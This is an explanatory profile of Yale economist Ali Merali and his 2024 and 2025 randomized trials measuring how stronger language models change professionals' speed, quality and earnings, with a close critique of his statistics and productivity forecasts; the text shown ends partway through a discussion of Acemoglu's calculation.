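# Ali Merali, Yale economics researcher on AI and productivity

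## Who Ali Merali is and what his research measures

Ali Merali, a researcher in Yale University's Department of Economics, studies how much more productive people become as artificial intelligence improves. In his experiments, professionals do paid tasks with the help of large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text and answer in ordinary language. Each participant is randomly assigned a model, ranging from weak early ones to ones near the frontier. Merali compares how long participants took, how good their work was and how much they earned per minute. In the first of his two experiments, in 2024, translators finished about 12% sooner for each tenfold increase in the computation used to train their model. In the second, in 2025, consultants, data analysts and managers finished about 8% sooner for each year of progress in the models.

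### Career record

Merali's public record is short, and nearly all of it concerns those two experiments. He is the only author of both papers. The first, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), came out on 4 September 2024 and covers translation. He revised it in December 2024, keeping the title and adding a forecast for US productivity to the abstract. He submitted the second, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), on 24 December 2025. It has the same main title with a new subtitle, so the two are easy to confuse.

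Before each experiment, Merali filed a plan in the American Economic Association's registry of randomized trials. The entry for the translators is titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* (2024), and the entry for the other professions is titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025). Yale's review board approved the translation study on 16 July 2024. The trial was scheduled to run from 22 July to 9 August, and the paper came out less than four weeks after the scheduled end.

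In January 2026 Merali summarized the second paper on LessWrong, an online forum where many readers worry about the risks of AI. He gave the post the same title as the first registration, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* (2026). As of June 2026 his LessWrong profile showed no other post. Marginal Revolution, a widely read economics blog, also reprinted the second paper's abstract in *Claims about AI productivity improvements* (2026) and credited it to "Ali Merali of Yale University".

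None of these documents gives his degree stage, earlier education or adviser, and web searches found no personal site or CV.

In both papers, Merali thanks Jason Abaluck and Pascual Restrepo for comments and suggestions. Abaluck is a professor of economics at the Yale School of Management. According to a University of Akron biography, he studies how people and firms make decisions with imperfect information, often in health care. Restrepo's field is closer to Merali's. The MIT Stone Center lists him as an associate professor of economics at Yale who studies how automation affects jobs, wages and inequality. In the second paper, Merali also thanks Tom Cunningham, an economist at the AI evaluator METR who used to work at OpenAI. Charlie Harrison was the research assistant on the translation experiment, and Yejun Yun was the research assistant on the later one.

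### The grant, and what it says about his views

In July 2024 Open Philanthropy, a funder with a strong interest in AI safety, recommended a grant of $54,650 to Merali for a series of randomized trials "estimating how much model scale affects human performance on economically relevant tasks" (Good Ventures, *Ali Merali — Economics Research on AI Model Scaling Effects*, 2024). Open Philanthropy advised Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, on its giving. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), so the two names in Merali's acknowledgements refer to the same funder. Coefficient Giving is also helping to pay for his next projects, including ECONbench, a standing panel of professionals who will test new models as they appear.

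Open Philanthropy filed the grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", a label that comes from the call for proposals Merali answered. In Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, the funder argued that experts disagree about what LLM systems will be able to do within a few years, and that good policy and good safety work both depend on the answer. The first example on its list of projects to fund was randomized trials of LLMs and productivity, so an economist with no opinion on AI risk could have applied.

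Merali gives a narrower reason for the research in his LessWrong post. He writes that the link between a model's measured performance and the outcomes "that people directly care about is non-obvious", and that he wants to measure it. He takes no position on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) or on how governments should regulate AI, either in the post or in the main text of either paper, and web searches found no such statement elsewhere. The closest he comes is a plan to repeat his experiments on multi-day machine-learning research. Safety researchers watch this kind of work because AI that speeds it up could speed up its own development, but Merali does not make that connection in the post.

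### Training compute and scaling laws

The term "scaling law" in Merali's titles comes from machine learning, where it describes how a model changes as its developer spends more on training. The usual measure of that spending is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. In the translation paper, Merali puts an early customer-service model at around 10²³ operations, the original ChatGPT at around 10²⁴ and the larger models in his own experiment at around 10²⁵. He also says that the compute used to train frontier models grew roughly 5,000-fold between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023.

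A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text. At each step it assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and its error is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the continuation that actually came next. Researchers call the average of these errors the cross-entropy loss. A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39, which would fall to 0.69 if the probability were one half.

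In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that this loss falls along a remarkably regular curve as compute grows. The curve is a power law, which in its simplest form is

L = a · C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is the compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the data. What matters in this formula is the ratio between two amounts of compute. Multiplying C by ten always multiplies L by the same factor, 10^(−b). If b were 0.05, each tenfold increase would take about 11% off the loss, whether the developer went from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations or from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵. By Merali's account the trend held over seven orders of magnitude, meaning a ten-million-fold range of compute.

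Merali asks whether a similar regularity links compute to people's work, and calls such a link an economic scaling law. He states many of his results "per tenfold increase in compute", which readers can easily mistake for a claim about one particular upgrade.

In his first experiment, Merali estimated that each tenfold increase in the compute used to train a model saves translators about 51 seconds on a short text, or 12.3% of the roughly 414 seconds that translators with AI help took on average. A translator who takes 414 seconds with a model trained using 10²⁴ operations would therefore take about 363 seconds with a 10²⁵ model and 312 seconds with a 10²⁶ model. The second saving requires ten times as much additional compute as the first. Doubling the compute would save only about 15 seconds, because a doubling is 30% of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. A 70-fold increase, which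 Merali takes as the typical gap between one numbered GPT model and the next, would save about 94 seconds, or 22.7%.

A straight line like this cannot continue forever, because at 51 seconds a step, the translator's time would reach zero after a little more than eight steps. In the 2025 paper, Merali uses the logarithm of time instead, so each tenfold increase cuts the time by the same percentage. This gives his law the same mathematical form as Kaplan's, and the predicted time never reaches zero.

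### Why lower loss does not tell an economist how fast people work

Kaplan's curve doesn't answer Merali's question, because a model's loss cannot by itself determine its effect on work. The loss is an average over enormous amounts of text, whereas a worker's day consists of particular tasks. In an example from Coefficient Giving's call for proposals, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants access to GPT-4 in 2023. These consultants did many tasks faster and better than a control group but did some tasks worse, even though they all had the same model, with the same loss.

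People also have to read what the model produces, check it, and decide whether to keep it, and a better draft saves time only if they can tell that it is better. Many tests of AI leave this step out. Merali points out that even benchmarks built around economically valuable work, such as OpenAI's GDPval, generally grade the model's output alone. In his 2025 experiment, the models' own answers improved with compute, but the answers people submitted with the models' help did not.

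Most earlier experiments with people and AI models compared workers who had one AI tool with workers who had none. This measures the benefit at one moment, but not how it grows as models improve. Comparing different studies doesn't show this either. Merali cites a 14% productivity gain for call-center workers with an older model and a 40% gain on writing tasks with ChatGPT, which was trained with roughly ten times the compute. The better model may explain the gap, but so may the difference between answering customers and writing documents. The main idea of Merali's design is to separate these two effects by holding the tasks fixed and varying the model.

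### What the experiments measure

Merali's experiments are randomized controlled trials. He randomly assigns professionals to work with a stronger AI model, a weaker one, or no AI, so the groups are similar on average. If professionals chose their own models, the keenest and most skilled might choose the newest, and their natural speed would look like a benefit of the newer model.

Merali randomly assigns people to models, but the amount of compute used to train each model wasn't randomized. Models trained with more compute also tend to be newer, with better data and training methods. He can therefore say with some confidence that one group worked faster because of its model, but needs further assumptions to claim that compute made the model more useful. Recruiting more people doesn't help much, since each experiment compares only thirteen models. In the 2025 paper, he tries to separate the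 effect of compute from what he calls algorithmic progress, which he measures as the yearly gain left over after subtracting his estimate for compute.

Merali's three main outcomes are minutes per task, a grade out of seven from experienced professionals, and earnings per minute. Someone who finishes a $15 task in 30 minutes earns $0.50 a minute, and if good work brings a further $15 bonus, "total" earnings per minute rise to $1.00. The total combines speed and quality in a single number, but it depends on the bonus rule Merali chose. He paid the bonus for grades of six or higher in the translation experiment and five or higher in the later one, so the total earnings figures from the two experiments are not directly comparable.

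Merali describes both trials as preregistered. Preregistration means publishing a study's design and planned analysis before collecting the data, which makes it harder for a researcher to try many comparisons and report only the ones that came out well. Merali registered the translation trial on 9 July 2024, thirteen days before its planned start. He committed to testing how productivity changes with the logarithm of compute, and whether that change depends on the translator's ability or the difficulty of the task. These questions are public, but the full analysis plan, which specifies the exact regressions, is available only on request.

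The records for the second experiment are less consistent. In May 2025 Merali registered a trial with sixteen models and 250 people in five professions, including solicitors and software engineers. The paper reports thirteen models and more than 500 people in three professions. For this experiment, it also cites the registration number of the translation trial. Researchers change their plans for many ordinary reasons, and a larger sample is usually an improvement.

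The choice of headline result is a bigger concern. In the public part of the May 2025 entry, Merali named the relation between productivity and compute as his main analysis. But he opens the paper's results on model progress with the 8% saving per year of model release date, which combines the effect of compute with everything else that improved over those years. The private plan may well include that analysis, but while it stays private, "preregistered" is good evidence that Merali planned the experiment in advance and weaker evidence that he planned to lead with the 8%.

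## The 2024 experiment with 300 translators

For his first experiment, Merali recruited 300 professional translators through Freelancer and Fiverr, two websites where clients hire people for small jobs. A third translated from English into Spanish, a third into Hindi and a third into Arabic. All of them needed at least a year of professional experience and some paid translation work in the past year, and had to agree to have their AI use monitored. On average, they rated their familiarity with AI tools at 4.15 out of 5.

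### How the experiment worked

Each translator first translated a baseline text without AI or other software. Merali used this text to measure their starting speed and excluded anyone whose translation was too poor. The translators then translated five more texts, with either one of thirteen LLMs or no AI. Before each text, they practiced with the model he had assigned.

The six texts were single paragraphs of roughly 70 to 115 words. Three read like abstracts of economics papers, on drug prices, property tax and charitable giving. The others were a parliamentary question about a bad harvest, an anecdote about a football coach's deal with Pepsi, and a literary passage. Translators rated how closely the tasks resembled their usual work at an average of 3.53 out of 5.

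Translators received $10 for finishing all six texts, plus $2 for each one that scored at least six out of seven. Each score was the average of grades from three professional translators, who could earn up to double their pay by grading close to the other graders. This bonus makes the grades more consistent, but it also gives graders a reason not to mark down an error that the others will probably miss.

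In the trial's registration, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, Merali planned for 336 translators and fourteen groups, one for each model and one without AI, with 120 translations per group. With 300 people he got about 107 per group, a small shortfall. More importantly, he registered three main questions but answers only two in the paper. The missing question is whether the effect of compute differs by language, with language serving as a measure of task difficulty.

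### What any AI model did for translators

Translators without AI took an average of 600.7 seconds per text, while those using one of the thirteen models averaged 413.8 seconds, or 31.1% less. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size is uncertain because only 108 of the 1,500 translations were done without AI. Merali's standard error is 51 seconds, so the true time saved could plausibly be anywhere from about 87 to 287 seconds. A larger control group would have narrowed that range, but it would have left fewer people to compare the models with one another, which was the purpose of the experiment.

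The average grade rose from 4.51 without AI to 4.71 with it. Merali describes this gain as not statistically significant (p = 0.148, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up about 15% of the time if AI made no difference). When he adjusts for language and text in his appendix, the gain is 0.24 points, with a p-value of about 0.02. This adjustment accounts for the large differences in grades between languages. Arabic translations scored about 1.7 points below Spanish ones, and Hindi translations about 0.6 points above. The adjusted result suggests that AI probably improved the translations slightly.

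### What ten times more compute did

Merali then left out the group without AI and compared the thirteen models. He fitted a straight line relating each outcome to the base-10 logarithm of training compute. He also reported each result per "GPT-jump", his name for the 70-fold increase between numbered GPT models. Since log₁₀(70) ≈ 1.845, a 12.3% saving per tenfold increase becomes 12.3 × 1.845 ≈ 22.7% per GPT-jump.

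| Outcome | Per tenfold increase in compute | Per GPT-jump |
|---|---|---|
| Time per text | 12.3% less | 22.7% less |
| Grade | 0.18 standard deviations higher | 0.33 standard deviations higher |
| Total earnings per minute | 16.1% higher | 29.7% higher |

The training compute of the thirteen models Merali tested varied by a factor of just over 100, only slightly more than the increase from one GPT generation to the next. A forecast for the next generation therefore has to assume that the trend continues beyond the range he tested.

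Most of the time savings came from using any model at all. AI saved translators 187 seconds on average, and each tenfold increase in compute saved about 51 more. Quality depended more on which model they used. On Merali's fitted line, a model with a tenth of the typical compute would lower the average grade to about 4.45, slightly below the average for translators working without AI.

The 12.3% figure is probably too high for a typical text. Merali calculated it by dividing the saving in seconds by the average time, which gives very slow translations a lot of influence. In the December 2024 revision he added a regression on the logarithm of time, in which halving a three-minute task counts as much as halving a thirty-minute one. It implies a saving of about 9% per tenfold increase, or 16% per GPT-jump, with a plausible range of about 2% to 15% per tenfold increase. He kept 12.3% as the headline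 figure. The 9% figure is the better comparison for the effect of about 6% in his 2025 experiment, which he also estimated with logarithms.

#### The earnings result

Merali's preferred measure of productivity was total earnings per minute, which averaged $1.18 and rose by $0.19 for each tenfold increase in compute. He reports a p-value of 0.001 for this increase, but the estimate and standard error in his table imply about 0.01. That is still reasonable evidence of an effect, though much weaker than the paper suggests.

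The average earnings per minute are surprisingly high. The $10 base payment, spread evenly over six texts, is $1.67 per text, or $3.67 with the bonus. A translator who took the average 414 seconds and won the bonus would earn about $0.53 a minute, less than half the reported average. The average is probably higher because some people finished extremely quickly. Someone who submitted a model's draft after one minute and won the bonus would earn $3.67 a minute, and a few people like that can raise the average a lot. So the 16.1% may depend heavily on how often people could submit a draft almost untouched.

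Hindi translators earned about $1.48 a minute more than Spanish translators, nearly eight times the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. Arabic translations averaged roughly 3.4 out of seven, far below the six needed for a bonus, so a better model could raise an Arabic translator's grade by a full point and usually bring no extra money. Merali did not report a comparison by language, which would have shown whether the earnings gain came mainly from one group.

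#### How certain the estimates are

Each translator supplied five of the 1,500 observations. Five translations by one person provide less information than five by different people, since a fast translator is likely to be fast every time. Researchers usually account for this by clustering standard errors by person, but Merali doesn't say whether he did.

His tables suggest that he didn't. In an ordinary regression with one explanatory variable and no clustering, the share of variation explained must equal

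R² = t² / (t² + n − 2)

where t is the estimate divided by its standard error and n is the number of observations. For grades and compute, t is 5.85 and n is 1,391, which gives an R² of 0.024. This is exactly the value in Merali's table, and his regressions for earnings and for any AI use match in the same way. Clustering would normally break the match.

The standard errors could be much too small if people kept the same model for all five texts. If Merali instead drew a new model for each text, as he had planned in the registration, the problem would be mild, because each person's natural speed would be spread across several models. The control group contains 108 translations, which isn't a multiple of five, so at least one person must have worked both with and without AI, which fits the registered plan.

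### Slower translators gained more

Merali also asked whether better models help weaker translators more. He split the translators at the median time taken on the baseline text, calling the faster half "high-skill" and the slower half "low-skill". This split measures speed, so the "low-skill" group may include people who were slow because they were careful.

Merali reports that the faster half of translators saved 4.9% of their time for each tenfold increase in compute, while the slower half saved 21.1%. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.017). But the estimate for the faster half is a saving of 20.8 seconds with a standard error of 20.4, so it can't be distinguished from zero, though the true saving may be as much as a minute.

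The fourfold gap also depends on how Merali calculated the percentages. He divided both savings by about the same overall average, roughly 427 seconds. But his regression implies that the faster half took only about 233 seconds per text with AI, and the slower half about 600. Relative to each group's own average, the faster half saved about 10% and the slower half about 15%. Slower translators still saved far more seconds, which matters to an employer paying by the hour. But their proportional advantage was modest, and it gives only weak support to the idea that better models will narrow wage gaps. Merali still described the difference as fourfold in his January 2026 LessWrong post, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*.

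### Later evidence on AI-assisted translation

Merali acknowledges that the study covers one skill, that the tasks were short, and that the models spanned little more than two orders of magnitude of compute. He still used the results to forecast that AI would raise US productivity by just under 7% over a decade. The experiment is now more than two years old, so its results apply to people working with models from mid-2024.

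A workplace study from the same period found smaller gains. Martikainen (2025), in *Evaluation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Implementation Impacts in Social and Health Care*, followed four in-house translators at a Finnish public health and social care provider between March and June 2024. They translated 14% faster when editing GPT-4's output than when starting from scratch. Merali's pooled result, expressed the same way, is a 45% increase in speed. The Finnish translators ranged from 2% slower to 102% faster, and the one who slowed down supplied 61% of the data. Counting all four equally raises the average gain to 37%. The study is too small to settle how large the typical benefit is, but it shows that a real office can get much less than an online experiment would suggest.

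In the study *Machine translation for language access in government settings*, 27 professionals worked on English-to-Spanish government documents. Editing machine translations was significantly faster than translating from scratch, and overall quality was similar. This supports Merali's basic finding that AI help saves time, and the texts were closer to ordinary paid work.

It is less clear whether more compute is what makes a model useful. In *Extending CREAMT* (Castaldo, Castilho and colleagues, 2025), four literary translators translated excerpts from Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake* into Italian. The work took 116 minutes in total from scratch, 120 minutes with GPT-3.5's drafts and 64 minutes with GPT-4's, a bigger difference between models than Merali's line would predict. But it took 87 minutes with a small Mistral model that the researchers had trained further on modern literature,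 33 minutes less than with the larger GPT-3.5, so specialized training can evidently make up for a lot of size.

Tests without human editors had similar results. *Translation Analytics for Freelancers II* (Balashov, VanHorn and colleagues, 2026) compared translations of more than a thousand sentences from a medical guide. On automatic scores, the best models that could run on a single consumer graphics card matched or beat GPT-5.2, and the top commercial translation engines did better than both. Merali's slope is therefore an average over the models he chose, and a poor guide to choosing between two models.

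Raw machine translation has meanwhile become good enough to change the human's job. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, looked at expert ratings from WMT, an annual machine-translation competition. In 2022 and 2023, the human reference translation came first in five of six language pairs. In 2024 it came first in none of three, and for English to Spanish it ranked eighth of fifteen. An editor who starts from a draft better than their own has less to rewrite and spends more of the job looking for the occasional serious mistake.

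People are not especially good at catching errors in machine translations. In *Smarter edits?*, van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026) planted serious errors in machine translations and gave the texts to eight professional translators. With ordinary editing, the translators fixed about 62% of the planted errors. Highlighting suspected errors raised this to about 90%, although the researchers had added some highlights by hand where the software missed an error. None of the extra help made the translators faster or raised the overall quality score. A measure like Merali's, which combines speed with an overall grade, could easily fail to reflect this kind of improvement.

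Leading models also still mistranslate some texts that people translate correctly. For the *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026), Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues collected 3,456 such texts in 109 languages. In one, two nurses share the men's 100-meter world record, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both used a feminine Czech word for "nurses". The researchers accepted only examples that most of the models they tried got wrong, so the collection doesn't show how often such mistakes occur in ordinary work. But it suggests that a client who can't tolerate errors still has a reason to pay for a translator.

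Merali fixed the price of each text in advance, so translators who worked faster earned more per minute. In a real market, clients can cut their rates or send less work, so a translator can become much more productive by Merali's measure and still earn less. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), one study of freelancers found that translators completed fewer tasks and earned less after ChatGPT's release. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes similar findings for freelance writing and translation, along with doubts about whether AI or a weaker economy explains the wider fall in demand for work exposed to AI.

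## The 2025 experiment with consultants, data analysts and managers

In his second experiment, Merali replaced single-paragraph translations with office tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. More than 500 people took part, divided roughly evenly between consultants, data analysts and managers. Most came from Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to join studies, and he recruited a smaller group of experienced professionals directly. Applicants had to earn more than $40,000, have at least a year's experience in their profession and pass a screening survey. About 90% didn't get through. Nearly half of the participants had five or more years of experience. Participants rated their familiarity with AI tools at 3.62 out of 5, lower than the translators' 4.15.

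### Tasks, models and pay

The experiment had nine tasks, three for each profession. In one, a data analyst calculated confidence intervals for four versions of an online grocer's checkout page and recommended one of them. In another, a consultant planned a skincare brand's response to a viral video about skin irritation. In a third, a manager chose between three steel suppliers for a $50 million construction bid. Merali calls five of the tasks, including these three, non-agentic because they consist mostly of analysis and writing. He calls the other four agentic because they need several steps and outside tools, such as finding figures in long IMF reports or building a Gantt chart (a project timeline) in a spreadsheet.

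A submission earned $15 if it scored at least two out of seven, and $30 if it scored five or more. The graders had over five years of experience in the same field. Merali says in his LessWrong post, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, that the thirteen models ranged from Llama-2, which Meta released in 2023, to GPT-5. One reader replied that they lost interest in the paper when they couldn't find out which models he had used.

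Merali's regressions on AI users cover 316 submissions, or about 24 per model, compared with roughly 107 per model in the translation experiment. About 160 more submissions came from people without AI. This experiment is therefore better than the translation experiment at comparing AI with no AI, but much worse at comparing models.

### How the experiment differed from the registered plan

In the May 2025 registration, Merali planned for each of 250 people to do a baseline task to measure their ability and then three more tasks, for a total of 750 submissions. Twice as many people took part, but they did about one task each, so he got only 479 submissions with a grade above zero, over a third fewer than planned. Having about one task per person avoids the repeated observations from the same person that affected the translation results.

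Merali also registered the question of whether the effect of compute depends on the worker's ability. None of the paper's thirty tables contains the answer, so readers cannot check whether weaker consultants gain more from better models, as he had reported for slower translators.

The registered end date was 31 July 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, so Merali must have collected at least some of the data later than planned. The paper gives the translation trial's registration number, probably because of a copying error. The May 2025 entry is AEARCTR-0015945.

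### What any AI model did

Merali reports that people with AI earned 81% more per minute before bonuses and 146% more including bonuses. Both percentages are too high because he divided the gains by the wrong number.

Merali calculated an 81% gain before bonuses by dividing an increase of $0.56 a minute by $0.69, which he describes as the average for people without AI. But $0.69 is the constant in a regression that also adjusts for profession and task. That constant is the predicted value for the profession and task used as the reference case, and it can be far from the group's average. His regression without adjustments shows that people without AI averaged $0.98. Arithmetic from his tables then gives unadjusted gains of about 50% before bonuses and 71% with them. Dividing his adjusted gains by the true averages gives 57% and 79%. These are still large effects, and the 81% figure matters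 beyond this paper because Merali's forecast of 20% productivity growth starts from it.

The effect on time was much smaller. People without AI took 26.7 minutes on average and people with AI took 25.0, about 6% less. Adjusting for profession and task raises the saving to 2.4 minutes, or 9%. Neither figure is statistically significant, and the adjusted one is compatible with anything from a saving of six minutes to an increase of more than one minute.

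Average earnings per minute can rise by half while average time hardly changes, because very fast workers pull up the earnings average. This probably happened in the translation experiment. If two people each finish a $15 task in 25 minutes, both earn $0.60 a minute. If one takes five minutes and the other 45, their average time is still 25 minutes, but they earn an average of $1.67 a minute. AI probably helped some people finish extremely quickly and helped the rest much less. For an employer who pays by the hour, the 6% to 9% fall in average time is a better guide to the savings than the 81%.

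Merali attributes about 53% of the gain in total earnings to speed and 47% to quality. But he counts all the extra bonus money as a gain from quality, even though working faster also lets people who would have won the bonus anyway earn it in less time. If we hold the bonus's share of earnings at the level of the group without AI, speed accounts for roughly 70% of the gain in his unadjusted figures.

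The effect on quality is easier to trust. The average grade rose from 3.61 without AI to 4.17 with it, and adjusting for profession and task barely changes the difference. In the translation experiment, by contrast, the clear benefit was time saved, though AI may also have slightly improved quality.

### The 8% fall in task time per year

Merali measured progress by relating the logarithm of task time to each model's release month, counting from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Log time fell by 0.0069 per month, which means task time fell by about 8% over twelve months, with a plausible range of roughly 0.5% to 15%. Merali describes this as saving "several minutes" on a typical 25-minute task, but 8% of 25 minutes is two minutes.

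The bigger problem is that he included the people without AI, who supplied about a third of the data, and assigned them to month zero. If every model, old or new, had cut task time by the same 15%, the fitted line would still slope downward, because the people at month zero would be slower than everyone else. So the 8% combines the benefit of having any AI with the benefit of having a newer model.

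For his analysis of training compute, Merali used only the people with AI. The results look very different:

| Outcome | Per year of release date, including people without AI | Per tenfold increase in compute, AI users only |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 8% less (p ≈ 0.04) | 5.9% less (p ≈ 0.31) |
| Base earnings per minute | $0.23 more (p < 0.01) | $0.12 more (p ≈ 0.30) |
| Total earnings per minute | $0.44 more (p < 0.01) | $0.22 more (p ≈ 0.30) |
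| Grade, non-agentic tasks | 0.38 points higher (p < 0.01) | 0.03 points lower (p ≈ 0.85) |

(The yearly dollar and grade figures are twelve times the monthly estimates in Merali's tables, and the p-values for earnings come from dividing his estimates by their standard errors.)

All four yearly results are significant, but none of the compute results are. Merali bases his claim that people's work did not improve with better models on the right-hand column of the grades row. But quality improved by more than a third of a point each year by the method he uses for his headline result on speed.

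Newer models may still have been faster to work with. Release date also reflects improvements that compute doesn't measure, and the compute regressions have fewer observations. A yearly regression on AI users alone would help separate these explanations, but none of the thirty tables contains one. Until Merali publishes one, the 8% is weak evidence that people work faster each year because models keep improving.

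### Dividing the gain between compute and algorithms

Merali attributes 56% of the yearly gain to greater training compute and 44% to algorithmic progress, the part left over. For the compute part, he combines his estimate per tenfold increase with growth in compute of about sixfold a year:

Total: 12 × 0.0069 ≈ 0.083

Compute: log₁₀(6.2) × 0.0608 ≈ 0.048

Remainder: 0.083 − 0.048 = 0.035

These numbers give 58% and 42%, the split Merali uses in the paper's discussion section. The 56% may come from an alternative version of the yearly estimate, 0.0071 a month, combined with compute growth of 6.1 times a year, which he also mentions. The difference matters little given the uncertainty in the compute estimate. If the total is held fixed, compute could explain anywhere from none to all of the gain within that estimate's 95% range.

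The subtraction is also flawed because the total comes from data that include people without AI, while the compute estimate comes from data that exclude them. Some of the remainder may therefore be the one-time benefit of getting any AI model, rather than of better algorithms. Merali also says that the remainder includes users learning to work with AI, but a general rise in users' skill over the years can't explain why participants with newer models were faster, since they all worked in the same experiment whichever model they got.

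A LessWrong reader also objected that compute and algorithms improve at the same time, so a regression on compute alone will attribute to compute some of the benefit of better algorithms. The usual remedy is to include both release date and compute in one regression. Merali writes in the paper that he does this, but no such regression appears in his tables. With only thirteen models, it might not have been very informative anyway.

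In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined scores from 38 benchmarks into one scale of model capability. They then compared models within three Llama families. The models in each family differ in size but share data and training methods, so the researchers could estimate the effect of compute separately from that of algorithms. They concluded that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

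On Merali's own compute slope, the remainder of 0.035 has the same effect as 3.8 times more compute per year. That is lower than the sixfold estimate from Ho and colleagues, but their range is 1 to 50, so the two estimates don't conflict. They also measure different things, since a model can improve a lot on benchmarks without saving a manager much time.

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, gave algorithms a larger role in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that they have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). Labs usually keep these figures secret, so Merali presumably had to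 rely on outside estimates for closed models like GPT-5. Random errors in those estimates would make compute look less useful than it is, the opposite of the bias the LessWrong reader described. Merali's data can't show which bias is larger, so his split between compute and algorithms is best read as a rough illustration.

### Why better models did not lead to better grades

For the non-agentic tasks, Merali collected answers from eleven models working alone and had experts grade them by the same standard. Their grades rose by 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged above 6 out of 7. People without AI averaged 3.52, while those with AI averaged about 4.3, and the strength of their model made little difference.

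Merali concludes that people tend to improve weak drafts but make strong ones worse. The weaker models scored about 3.3 to 3.7 on their own, so the people using them improved the output. The strongest scored between 5 and 6, so the people using them seem to have made it worse. In the paper he writes that participants "actively degrade" strong output. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* he says more cautiously that the exact mechanisms are unknown and that he didn't design the experiment to reveal them.

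Some LessWrong readers doubted that the grades were flat. One fitted a line by eye to Merali's graph and estimated that grades rose by about 0.3 points per tenfold increase in compute, whereas Merali reports a fall of 0.03. Merali replied that each point on the graph is the average for one model. Some models had more submissions than others, and some had a larger share of hard tasks, so his regression can differ from a line drawn through the points. The reader then asked for error bars, and another thought the result depended heavily on two outliers.

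Merali's tables allow a rough estimate of those error bars. The 167 non-agentic submissions from AI users work out to about thirteen per model, so a model's average grade could easily be off by a whole point in either direction. The slope is also uncertain and could plausibly be as high as about 0.27 points per tenfold increase. That is still well below the 0.51 for models working alone, and chance probably doesn't explain the gap (p ≈ 0.01, treating every submission as independent). So people probably did miss out on much of the improvement in the models, but Merali's phrase on LessWrong, "does not scale at all", is too strong.

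It is less clear that people spoiled good drafts. A model working alone received the full task, but a participant might have pasted in only part of it, or asked a few narrow questions and written the memo themselves. In that case the model never produced an excellent answer for them to spoil. This seems plausible because someone with the best model could have pasted in the task, submitted the answer within minutes and had a good chance of earning $30. Merali's website monitored how people used the models, so he may have the records to check this, but the paper doesn't analyze them.

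Participants may also have used other AI tools. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed sixteen experts who had worked on trials like Merali's. Keeping participants to their assigned conditions was a recurring difficulty, because AI is now part of much everyday software. Someone working from home with Llama-2 had a reason to open a better chatbot in another window. If enough people did so, grades would look similar across models, and the benefit of AI over no AI would look smaller than it is.

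Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, offer a theoretical explanation based on workers' beliefs about how good their AI is. In their model, workers divide limited effort among several projects. When the AI improves, workers who judge it correctly spend less effort on each project and complete more projects, so their total output rises. Workers who overrate the AI reduce their effort per project too much, so a better model can lower their total output. Workers who underrate it still benefit, but more slowly, because they put too much effort into each project. Merali's participants rated their AI's helpfulness at an average of 3.58 out of 5. He doesn't break this rating down by model; a breakdown would give some indication of whether participants recognized a strong model.

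### Smaller gains on agentic tasks

AI helped less with agentic tasks, which required outside tools. Merali found that it raised total earnings by $1.58 a minute on non-agentic tasks but only $0.34 on agentic ones. The $0.34 gain isn't statistically distinguishable from zero, and the difference between the two gains is barely significant (p = 0.043). Grades rose by 0.82 points on non-agentic tasks and 0.27 on agentic ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

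Merali also claims that progress is slower on agentic tasks, with time falling by 4.8% a year compared with 10.7% on the others. The evidence for this is weak. When he adds his full set of controls, such as demographics and familiarity with AI, the estimates are about 9.6% for agentic tasks and 10.5% for the others. His compute estimates show a slightly larger time saving on agentic tasks, although none of them is significant.

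The experiment's design made a gap in the overall benefit likely. Participants had a text-only chatbot with limited access to tools. In one agentic task, they had to use two IMF documents to correct a junior analyst's inaccurate report on opening a textile factory in Greece. A chatbot that can't open the documents can improve the report's prose, but the participant still has to find the right interest rate and copy the relevant passages across. Merali acknowledges that his setup may understate what the models could do, and that AI tools on sale at the time already had many more agentic features. His results therefore don't describe current agents, which can read files, run calculations and edit spreadsheets themselves.

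## His forecast for US productivity and the projects that followed

Merali ends both papers with a forecast for the whole US economy. In 2024 he estimated that LLMs would raise productivity by 6.9% over the next decade, and in 2025 he increased the estimate to about 20%. The higher estimate is less reliable because Merali's formula calls for a cost saving, and in 2025 he used a productivity gain instead. With the corresponding cost saving and otherwise the same inputs, the formula gives about 7%.

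### Acemoglu's calculation

Both forecasts adapt a calculation by Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who expects AI to have modest effects on growth. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), first released as a working paper in 2024, relies on a version of Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, a small fall in an activity's cost raises overall productivity by the percentage saved multiplied by the activity's share of the economy. If bookkeeping makes up 2% of the economy and its cost falls by 10%, overall productivity rises by about 0.2%.

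Acemoglu multiplies four numbers to get the effect of AI:

- 19.9%, the share of tasks exposed to AI
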